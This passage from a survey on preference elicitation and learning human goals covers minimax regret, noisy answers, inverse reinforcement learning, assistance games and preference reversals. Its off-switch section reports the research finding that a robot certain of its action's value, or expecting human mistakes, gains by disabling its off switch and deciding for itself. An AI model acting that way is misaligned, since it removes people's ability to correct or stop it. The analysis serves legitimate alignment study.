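The true minimax regret is at least the figure from step 1, because the short list may leave out the worst rival, and at most the figure from step 2, because the agent could always recommend that option. An agent that runs out of time therefore still knows a range for it. The agent seldom needs many rivals. For the car problem, it found the exact answer with 63 rivals in 15 seconds. A house-buying problem with 48 million possible homes took seven rivals and half a second.

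### Questions that reduce regret

If the remaining regret is too high, the agent asks another question. The simplest strategy in the 2006 work is "halve largest gap". The agent finds the table entry with the widest gap between its upper and lower limits, and asks whether the true value lies above or below the midpoint. This strategy guarantees that minimax regret is no more than ε after

n × log₂(m / ε)

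questions, where n is the number of entries and m is the sum of the widest gaps in each table. The argument is short. Minimax regret can never exceed m, and every n questions reduce m by at least half. But the guarantee is weak in practice. With 150 entries, getting regret below a tenth of m could take about 500 questions.

Under the "current solution" strategy, the agent considers only the entries for the option it would recommend now and that option's worst rival, and asks about the one with the widest gap between its lower and upper limits. If the answer raises the recommended option's lower limit or lowers the rival's upper limit, the regret between them falls. If it moves only one of the other two limits, regret may stay the same.

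The agent can also ask the person to compare two flats directly. Flat C is the first recommendation, and flat A is one of the two flats that could beat it by the most, so the agent asks "A or C?". If the person picks A, w is at least 0.6 and flat A is certainly the best. If the person picks C, the agent even so switches its recommendation to flat B, because w is now at most 0.6 and B risks only 0.2, while C still risks 0.4 if w is 0. The answer to "B or C?" then identifies the best flat.

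The current solution strategy is a rule of thumb and doesn't always find the best next question. Asking "A or B?" would have reduced maximum regret to 0.1 whatever the answer, while asking "A or C?" can leave it at 0.2. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that their result about recommendation sets also holds for minimax regret, so the best pair to recommend is again a best pair to ask about. In this example, that pair is A and B, because the better of the two is never more than 0.1 below the best flat.

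Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, found that an agent often gets stuck if it always asks the question whose worst-case answer would reduce maximum regret the most. Suppose a safe flat is certainly worth 0.5, and two unseen flats could each be worth anything from 0 to 1. The safe flat has the smallest maximum regret, 0.5. The agent could ask whether the first unseen flat is worth more than some value, but if the answer is no, the second might still be worth 1, and maximum regret stays at 0.5. The same is true of any question about the second flat. Since no question is guaranteed to reduce maximum regret, the agent stops asking.

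Scoring questions by the average of the two possible improvements creates a different problem. The highest-scoring question would be whether the first unseen flat is worth at least 1, because a yes would end the search. But a yes is practically impossible, and the agent learns nothing from a no, so it would ask the same question again. Wang and Boutilier solve this by weighting each improvement by the probability of the answer. If all values are equally likely, the agent asks whether the flat is worth more than 0.75. This rule did considerably better than the other two in their experiments. It brings probabilities back, but only to choose questions, so if they are wrong, the agent asks less useful questions but the limit on regret still holds.

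### From simulated users to real ones

Boutilier and colleagues tested the strategies on a version of the car-rental problem with 150 utility parameters, averaging the results over 45 simulated users. Minimax regret started at about 18% of the utility of the best car. With the current solution strategy, it fell below 2% after 80 questions and was almost zero by 160. Halve largest gap did much worse because some of its questions were about combinations of features that no available car had. In the house-buying problem, the current solution strategy reduced regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions.

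The exact calculation for the cars took 83 seconds per question, too long for a conversation. Stopping it after five seconds made almost no difference to how useful the questions were. A faster strategy, which took a tenth of a second, also worked well. The agent finds the car that would be best if every entry were at its upper limit and the one that would be best if every entry were at its lower limit. It then asks about whichever entry for those two cars has the widest gap between its limits.

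These results show that the agent can find the relevant questions in a very large problem, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it would work with people. Few customers would answer 80 questions to rent a car, and Boutilier and colleagues consider 160 reasonable only when the stakes are high. The simulated users also never made a mistake and could compare any quantity with any threshold.

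Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, studied 40 people using a program that helps students find rented housing. UTPREF keeps an incomplete generalised additive model of each user's preferences and recommends homes by minimax regret. The study examined whether the method finds homes that are nearly the best for the user, and whether people understand and accept minimax regret. A simulation can't answer the second question, because a simulated user has no opinion about the rule. The study also examined whether questions that are strictly valid in decision theory produce more accurate assessments, since a valid question about one table of scores can be hard for a person to answer.

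### When an answer is wrong

An agent using the strategies of Boutilier and colleagues asks only questions whose possible answers are all consistent with what the person has already said. A mistaken answer therefore never shows up as a contradiction.

Suppose the person's true w is 0.7 and they accidentally pick B over A. The agent keeps only values of w up to 0.5, recommends flat B, and calculates a maximum regret of 0.1. The person's actual loss is 0.4. The agent then asks "B or C?", and the person truthfully picks C. The agent concludes that w lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and recommends flat C, with a calculated regret of zero. The person still loses 0.1, and no later answer can make the agent recommend flat A.

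Wang and Boutilier note that maximum regret can't rise as the agent learns more, since each answer only removes utility functions from the set. Wrong answers also remove utility functions, so a fall in maximum regret doesn't show that the recommendations are getting better. Careful answers can also mislead the agent. Hines cites strong psychological evidence that people may systematically depart from expected utility theory when they face risk, and shows that standard elicitation can be incompatible with a leading alternative theory.

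### Keeping doubtful answers in proportion

Adam and Destercke, in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, attach a confidence level between 0 and 1 to every answer. The person can supply it, or the designer can fix it in advance. These levels determine how possible each utility function is. If the person picks flat B over A with confidence 0.7, values of w below 0.5 have possibility 1, and values above 0.5 have 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. These degrees are not probabilities, so they don't have to add up to 1.

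The agent calculates maximum regret for each level of possibility and takes a weighted average. Among the fully possible values, flat B has a maximum regret of 0.1. Among all values with possibility at least 0.3, its maximum regret is 1. The weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so the result is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37. The agent still recommends B, but with a much higher regret than the 0.1 it would calculate if it took the answer as certain. With confidence 1, the method is ordinary minimax regret.

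Now suppose the person also says, with confidence 0.9, that they prefer A to C. This gives possibility 1 to values of w above 0.6 and possibility 0.1 to lower values. One way to combine the answers is to take the smaller of the two possibilities for each w. Values above 0.6 then get 0.3 and all the others get 0.1. No value is fully possible any more, so the two answers contradict each other. Adam and Destercke measure the contradiction as 1 minus the highest remaining possibility, which is 0.7 here. Bayes' rule hides the contradiction because the agent rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 after every answer.

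In each of 200 simulations, an agent questioned a simulated user about 30 options scored on four criteria. The user answered correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise, so about 15% of answers were wrong. The agent stopped when it detected a contradiction, when its calculated regret reached zero, or after 15 questions.

| Confidence the agent gave each answer | Average actual regret | 95% interval |
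|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary minimax regret) | 0.105 | 0.082–0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063–0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030–0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032–0.055 |

The agent sometimes detected a contradiction as early as the third question. Much of the benefit probably came from stopping at that point, before more wrong answers could do damage. Doubting the answers makes the interview longer, because lower confidence makes calculated regret fall more slowly even if every answer is right. If no contradiction appears, calculated regret remains an upper limit on actual regret, but this is no longer guaranteed once errors occur. A contradiction also doesn't show which answer was wrong, or whether the form of the utility function was wrong instead. Adam and Destercke leave fixing the problem to future work.

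### Counting mistakes

*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that can continue when a person's answers contradict each other. The agent starts with several thousand randomly chosen sets of weights, each a candidate for the person's true preferences. After every answer, it adds one to the mistake count of each candidate that conflicts with that answer. It treats a candidate as plausible if its count is within two of the lowest count, and it stops when the same option is best under every plausible candidate. In the flats example, the accidental choice of B over A would add one mistake to every w above 0.5, but those values would all remain plausible.

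As the person answers more questions, candidates that resemble them gradually accumulate fewer mistakes than the others. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and a candidate disagrees with the person's true preferences on ten of the questions asked. The person answers about nine of those ten correctly, and each correct answer counts as a mistake for the candidate. The one wrong answer counts as a mistake for the true weights. On average the candidate makes eight more mistakes than the true weights, and the gap is very unlikely to be two or less.

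Escamocher and colleagues compared the method with others on simulated choices among 1,000 options, with 10% of answers wrong. The ranges below cover problems with three to six criteria, and each figure is the average of 100 runs.

| Method | Runs that found the best option | Average number of questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, current solution | 28–60% | 4.6–16.7 | 3.4–4.1 |
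| Counting mistakes, asking about the options that most plausible candidates favour | 97–100% | 10.7–35.9 | 0.04 |
| Counting mistakes, asking questions that split the candidates evenly | 99–100% | 11.6–28.4 | 0.3–4.8 |
| Bayesian, greedy value of information | 97–100% | 12.1–35.9 | 2.6–5.5 |

Minimax regret needed the fewest questions because the agent treated every answer as correct. With three criteria, the agent asked 4.6 questions on average. A person has about a 62% chance of answering that many without a mistake, which is close to the 60% of runs that succeeded. But the test is harsh because it counts the second-best of 1,000 options as a failure, even though the person might hardly notice the difference.

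Counting mistakes was about as accurate as the Bayesian method, and its faster version took a small fraction of the time. The two methods are more similar than they look. If every answer has the same 10% chance of being wrong, each extra mistake makes a candidate nine times less probable under Bayes' rule. A candidate three mistakes behind the leader is 729 times less probable, so ignoring it changes little.

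Whether an allowance of two mistakes is enough depends on the error rate. In a test with four criteria, the method always found the best option when up to 15% of answers were wrong, but its success rate fell to 94% at 20% and 88% at 25%. Escamocher and colleagues prove that a larger allowance can make the chance of a wrong recommendation as small as the designer likes, though the agent then has to ask more questions. The proof assumes that each answer is more likely right than wrong, that errors are independent, and that one of the candidates matches the person's true preferences on every question. Errors would not be independent if, for example, someone misunderstood what "commute time" includes and made the same mistake every time the agent asked about it.

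## What can an agent learn from behaviour instead of answers?

Most of the methods so far ask the person questions. People also reveal what they want through their behaviour, such as which flats they visit and what they correct when an agent makes a mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers preferences from such behaviour by looking for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function gives each step of a task a utility. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and looks for the behaviour with the highest total utility.

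The agent still needs a response model. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people do better than chance and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If a person has goal θ, the probability that they take action a is

P(a | θ) = exp(β × Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b, θ))

The sum runs over every action b open to the person, and Q(a, θ) is the total utility they can expect after taking action a. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1/T. As β approaches 0, the person acts at random, and as β grows without limit, they take only the best actions and choose evenly among any that tie (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*).

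Suppose the agent considers w = 0.7 and w = 0.3 equally likely, and sees the person choose flat A from the three. At β = 2, someone with w = 0.7 picks A 44% of the time, and someone with w = 0.3 picks it 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that w = 0.7 is then 69%. After three independent choices of A, it is 92%. At β = 10, it is 98% after a single choice of A.

A demonstration of a longer task is a series of such choices, so the agent multiplies their probabilities. Corrections fit the same formula, because someone who pushes a robot away has chosen to stop it rather than let it continue. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret demonstrations, comparisons, pushes and even switching a robot off as choices among alternatives, which people often make without meaning to tell the robot anything.

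### The same behaviour fits opposite preferences

Different explanations can predict the same behaviour. Someone who always picks flat B may have a w of 0.2, which makes B the best of the three, and choose well. They may instead have a w of 0.8, which makes B the worst, and choose as badly as possible. Or they may not care about flats and pick B out of habit.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. The paper explains behaviour with a reward function R and a "planner" p, the process, rational or not, that turns R into actions. An agent that has watched someone long enough to predict everything they do knows p(R), but not p or R. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

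Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Some are as harmless as the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility scale, and the agent can resolve most of the rest by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different situations. But if the person may be irrational in unknown ways, more watching doesn't help. Whatever the agent does, its regret would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

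The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function, and they argue that it doesn't help:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can run one on the other to get the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
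2. Three empty explanations are almost that simple. The person wants nothing and just acts this way, or wants to do exactly what they do, or wants to avoid exactly that and always fails.
3. A sensible explanation is longer, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
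4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of a sensible explanation leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

A preference for simplicity therefore favours the empty explanations, and it can't separate a sensible account of someone's wants from its opposite. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, and the third step is a conjecture supported by examples. But the fourth step creates a problem even if the third is wrong.

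People still guess each other's wishes all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, and that an agent needs some too. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. If β is above zero, someone with w = 0.8 is unlikely to keep picking flat B, so the agent can dismiss the reversed explanation. But it allows only for random errors, and many human errors are systematic. Someone who wants to view flat A but puts off the viewing every week until another tenant takes the flat will look like someone who doesn't want it.

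Asking questions doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. The agent has to assume that people who say "flat B" usually mean it.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that helps people without trying to infer their goals. It continues a text, such as computer code, only as far as a language model can predict the continuation well enough. It therefore writes the routine parts and leaves the design decisions to the person. This avoids imposing a wrong guess, but the assistant can't help with the decisions where the person's preferences matter most.

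### Watching someone who is still learning

Someone new to a film service may sample several genres before finding out that they like thrillers. Their early choices are poor evidence of what they enjoy, yet IRL normally assumes that people already know how to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences while that person is still learning them, if the observer sees each choice but not how much the person enjoyed it. Their work is entirely mathematical, and what the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

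One model treats the person as a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well by predicting that the person's last choice is the best one. If each choice is worth between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is guaranteed to be at most 1 more than the upper limit on the person's total loss.

But an observer can count on learning only which option is best. Suppose the person watches thrillers every night from the start. They might enjoy only thrillers, or they might enjoy every genre equally. The person would be a no-regret learner in either case, so no observer can tell which is true. The service therefore can't know what to suggest when it runs out of thrillers.

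The other model is a learner who follows the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of their own utilities that gradually become correct. This person keeps choosing inferior options now and then, and chooses the better ones among them more often. The observer can therefore recover the whole set of utilities from how often the person picks each option. For example, someone with w = 0.7 and β = 2 will in the long run choose flat A 44.1% of the time, C 36.1% and B 19.8%. The gap in utility between A and C is then

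ln(44.1 / 36.1) / 2 = 0.10

and the same calculation for A and B gives 0.40. Both are correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero as choices accumulate, provided that the person's own estimates improve fast enough.

Mistakes are useful because a perfect chooser would reveal nothing about the options they never pick. But the method needs strong assumptions. The person must try every option at least once, and the guarantee is weak if they choose some options very rarely. The observer must also know β. If it assumed β = 1 in the example, it would calculate gaps twice as large as the real ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people, with limited reasoning, would not learn their own utilities perfectly. They also leave open whether an observer can guarantee a match to a Boltzmann learner's choice probabilities that is close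 by their stricter measure.

### A goal that both share but only one knows

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that a person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that this approach has two flaws. First, a robot that learned someone's reward function and adopted it as its own would try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing it to the person. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot poorly, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are.

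They propose what researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, and these parts:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after both have acted
- a goal θ, which only the person knows
- starting probabilities for the state and the goal, which both know
- a single reward function, R(state, person's action, machine's action; θ), which pays both players the same amount
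- a discount factor for later rewards.

The person will teach and the machine will ask when doing so increases the reward they share, even though the rules don't tell them to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a POMDP, the kind of planning problem that Boutilier used for choosing questions. The machine's probabilities for θ contain everything it needs to remember about the person's past actions.

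In their example, the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects efficient behaviour would infer from this that θ is well below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

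Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a robot learned from demonstrations which areas of a map were valuable. Demonstrations designed to teach led to less regret than efficient ones. The robot learned best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, many different goals were consistent with the same path, so the person had no way to tell it which was right.

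Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate how much such a robot can miss. A person and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes, X or Y, and two blocks are in place. The next block must go at the side for X, but can go at the side or on top for Y. An efficient person who wants Y will put it at the side half the time, so seeing a block there can at most double the odds that the goal is X. If the robot initially gave X a 30% chance, that chance rises only to 46%, so the robot completes Y. It also completes Y if the person puts the block on top, so the person has no way of getting X.

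The robot can do better by assuming that the person knows it is watching. Someone who wants Y could make that clear by putting the block on top, so someone who puts it at the side must want X. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where each goal has such a distinguishing action, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and gives the best possible result for the whole game. They demonstrate it only on the block-building example.

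People may not signal so carefully, however. Someone who wants Y but puts the block at the side without thinking will now get X. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that people can at least steer this robot, because it responds to what they do, whereas the first robot built Y regardless.

### When to let a person say no

An agent that is unsure of someone's preferences can announce its plan and let the person veto it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when this is worth doing. In the paper's model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

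Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the person knows which it is and never makes a mistake, they will allow the good action and veto the bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. They allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

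0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4, so in this example the robot gains from deferring as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would gain from deferring only to someone who erred less than 5% of the time.

In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

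where U is the action's value to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is never negative if the person is perfectly rational, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A veto is thus a kind of answer, and it has an expected value of information, which is 4 in the example when e = 0. A robot that is certain about U has nothing to learn from the person. If it expects them to make any mistakes, it does better by disabling the switch.

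If the person in the first example follows the Boltzmann formula with T = 5, they err only 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, so deferring is worth 4.8. But some people should not have a veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler being driven to preschool by a self-driving car, which should not let the child switch it off.

Making a robot less certain than its evidence justifies can make it defer more, but it also makes the robot less useful, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. The model also leaves out the person's time. If the time spent on each check counts as a loss of 1, the robot in the first example should defer only while e is below 0.3.

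A more serious limitation is that the veto is the robot's only source of information about the person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it can from that source, and decide for itself whether to act.

### Helping people build houses

Early experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in the computer game Minecraft from a plan that the assistant can't see. The building grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine types of block. The assistant watches the person and can also place or break blocks. Both players earn a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change.

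A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, produced an assistant that hardly helped. Laidlaw and colleagues think it learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network takes the history of both players' actions as input and predicts what belongs at each position and what the person will do next. During training, a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to simulate continuations and pick the assistant's actions. The trained network worked just as well without the search.

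The assistant also needed a realistic simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared several models with them. In the first three minutes, people completed 25% of a house. A PPO model that approximates Boltzmann rationality completed 79% but predicted individual actions very badly. A model that only imitated the recordings predicted actions best but completed 9%. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 26% and predicted almost as well as pure imitation, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant. Assistants trained with purely reward-seeking models, such as the PPO model, did worst. This is evidence against relying on Boltzmann rationality for long tasks, even if it works for a choice among three flats.

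Sixteen people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human expert, and with a real expert, in varying order. The table combines their ratings with results from simulations.

| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the assistant built in simulation | Average helpfulness rating from people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
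| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The 16 people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke others that were wrong for the same reason.

The study shows that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from behaviour alone and be useful to real people. But it was small, and houses are easy in one respect because their structure is regular. Half a roof is strong evidence of what the other half looks like, while someone's choice of flat is much weaker evidence of what they want from an office. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended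 Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) has since extended assistance games to language-model agents whose users revise their goals during a conversation.

### Watch, ask, or wait for a correction?

Watching takes none of the person's time, but the agent can't choose which choices it sees. Someone who picks the cheaper of two flats with the same commute reveals almost nothing about w. An agent could watch many such choices without learning whether to recommend flat A or flat B, which it could find out by asking a single question.

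Behaviour is also easier to misread than a choice from a list the agent provides, because the agent may not know what the person was choosing from. Suppose someone picks flat C without having seen the advertisement for flat A. They have shown only that w is above 0.4. An agent that assumes they saw all three flats will conclude that w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and it won't recommend A even if w is 0.9.

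The agent's third option is to act on its best guess and let the person correct it. With every w equally likely, asking "Which of the three?" gives an average utility of 0.76, or 0.74 if asking lowers utility by 0.02. Instead, the agent could book a viewing of flat C and let the person change the booking if they prefer another flat, which happens 80% of the time. If each correction also lowers utility by 0.02, the average is 0.76 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.744, slightly better than asking, because the agent is sometimes right the first time. But if the agent signs a lease and getting out of it lowers utility by 0.1, the average falls to 0.68.

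Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into a language-model assistant called REVOIR. It lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answers and corrections, and asks a question only if asking is worth more than acting. In one test, assistants had to answer ambiguous questions. REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions when users could correct a wrong answer than when they couldn't, and its total number of questions and corrections also fell. That total rose for every other method in the test.

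However, another language model simulated the users in this test. Human judges agreed with its decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. A real user may also fail to notice that an answer is wrong. The agent will then receive no correction and may treat the silence as approval.

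## What if people do not yet know what they want?

Most of the methods so far assume that the person already has a preference and the agent only has to find it. But a person may have any of several reasons for hesitating over how much a commute matters, and each calls for a different response.

| Situation | Example | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| The person has a settled preference that the agent hasn't learned | They have commuted for years and know exactly how much they mind | Ask, or watch what they choose |
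| The person has yet to discover their preference | They have never lived an hour from work | Suggest a trial, or show them what it would be like |
| The person cannot rank the options | They see no way to weigh evenings at home against savings | Explain what each option gives up, and leave the choice to them |
| The question itself shapes the preference | They choose flat A over flat B but say they would pay more for B | Ask in several ways, and point out the disagreement |

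People who can't rank two options may seem indifferent between them. If someone considers flats A and B equally good, a small cut in flat A's rent should make them prefer A. If they still can't choose after the cut, they were not indifferent. An agent that insists on an answer may get A half the time and B half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that pattern means w is close to 0.5, so the agent will confidently recommend flat C, though the person never said that a compromise would suit them. The agent would represent this person more accurately with a range of weights, say from 0.3 to 0.7, that no further question can narrow. Given that range, minimax regret would still select flat C, but only as a way of choosing without a preference.

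### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

The classic evidence that questions can shape preferences comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each was worth about $3.95 on average.

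The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and priced each one. In two of the three experiments, the price was the lowest at which they would sell the bet. In the other, it was the most they would pay to play it. Anyone who maximises expected utility would set a higher selling price for the bet they prefer.

| Experiment | Students | Safe bet chosen, but risky bet priced higher | Risky bet chosen, but safe bet priced higher |
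|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Real bets, selling prices | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the times students chose that bet. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet. They rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent, so they weren't reversing because they hardly cared which bet they played.

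Random errors can't explain the pattern either. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which people have a single true preference and occasionally report it wrongly. The best-fitting version requires the two kinds of reversal to be equally common, but in the first experiment one kind made up 42.5% of all responses and the other 3.1%. An agent that allows only for random noise would therefore misread these students no matter how many answers it collected.

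Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The ratio of the possible winnings affected the prices students set (a correlation of 0.55) but not their choices (−0.03). Their choices depended strongly on the difference between the possible losses (0.82), which did not affect their prices.

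The students who played for real money made each decision three times and heard their earlier answers before the last one. Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how a money pump could exploit them, and two refused to change anything. In one interview transcript, a student had chosen the safe bet all three times, but gave final prices of 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the risky one. A dealer could sell this student the risky bet for 550, swap it for the safe one, buy that back for 400 and gain 150 points each time.

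Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reported that gamblers at a Las Vegas casino also reversed their preferences. Grether and Plott's *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) found that reversals became more common when money depended on the answers, although critics have since argued that this conclusion depends on how one counts reversals. In some later experiments, reversals shrank or became less one-sided when people priced bets repeatedly and saw the results. Inexperience may therefore explain some of the effect, but an agent usually meets people who are making a decision for the first time.

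### The order of the questions

A standard gamble should give the same utility however the interviewer searches for the point of indifference. *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations* (Lenert, Cher and Goldstein, 1998) tested this in a randomised trial in which healthy volunteers valued living with symptoms of Gaucher's disease, an inherited illness. The trial used two computer programs that differed only in their search procedure. "Titration" usually moves through the probabilities in order, while "ping-pong" alternates between high and low ones. Utilities were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration. The gap remained when the volunteers repeated the test two and three weeks later, so they were not settling on a single true value.

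*Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants* (Brazier and Dolan, 2005) found a similar gap among 58 staff and students at a medical school. In the ping-pong method, an interviewer used a board with a pie chart to offer a 10% chance of full success, then 90%, 20%, 80% and so on. In the titration method, people marked a printed list of chances from 100% down to 0%. Each person valued seven health states, the first four with one method and the rest with the other. For the first four, titration gave values 0.04 to 0.14 higher than ping-pong. For the last three, the methods gave almost the same values, probably because earlier answers influenced later ones. The methods also differed in their visual aids and in who filled in the answers, so the order of the probabilities may not explain the whole gap.

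A difference of this size could easily change a recommendation. If titration put w at 0.65 and ping-pong put it at 0.53, the agent would recommend flat A after one interview and flat C after the other. Repeatedly halving the remaining range is also a search procedure, and there is no obvious reason to treat it as the neutral one.

### Correcting for distorted probabilities

Some inconsistencies are regular enough to correct. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($3,000) to be more than 0.8 × u($4,000), and the second requires it to be less, so no utility function can satisfy both.

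Hines and Larson (2010), in *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, deal with such answers using cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people actually judge risks. In this theory, people replace each probability p with a decision weight f(p). They give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. A commonly used formula is

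f(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.61, an 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.61, which makes $3,000 for certain attractive. Chances of 20% and 25% get similar weights, 0.26 and 0.29, so the option with the larger prize is more attractive.

A standard gamble then measures the wrong quantity. If someone is indifferent between flat A and a 70% chance of the ideal flat, their answer implies that w is f(0.7), which is 0.53. An agent that takes the answer literally sets w to 0.7 and recommends flat A, though the person would get 0.07 more from flat C.

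Hines and Larson simulated people who followed this formula and questioned them with ordinary standard gambles until maximum regret appeared to be at most 0.01. The actual loss exceeded that limit in about 30% of the runs, and by more than 0.15 in 4%. Hines later searched for the worst cases and found that, for 44% of the pairs of risky decisions, some plausible combination of utilities and weights broke the guarantee, by as much as 0.215 for people whose γ was within one standard deviation of the average.

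Their repair removes the weights from the answers without having to find the whole function f. The agent first looks for a probability p* that satisfies

f(p*) / f(1 − p*) = 1/2

It does this by asking the person to compare lotteries, halving the range for p* each time. p* is one third for someone who doesn't distort probabilities, and about 0.24 with the formula above.

The agent then takes two outcomes whose utilities it knows, s and the better outcome t. It asks the person for an outcome v such that a 1 − p* chance of v is as good as a p* chance of t, with s as the alternative in both lotteries. If the two are equally good, then

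f(1 − p*) × (u(v) − u(s)) = f(p*) × (u(t) − u(s))

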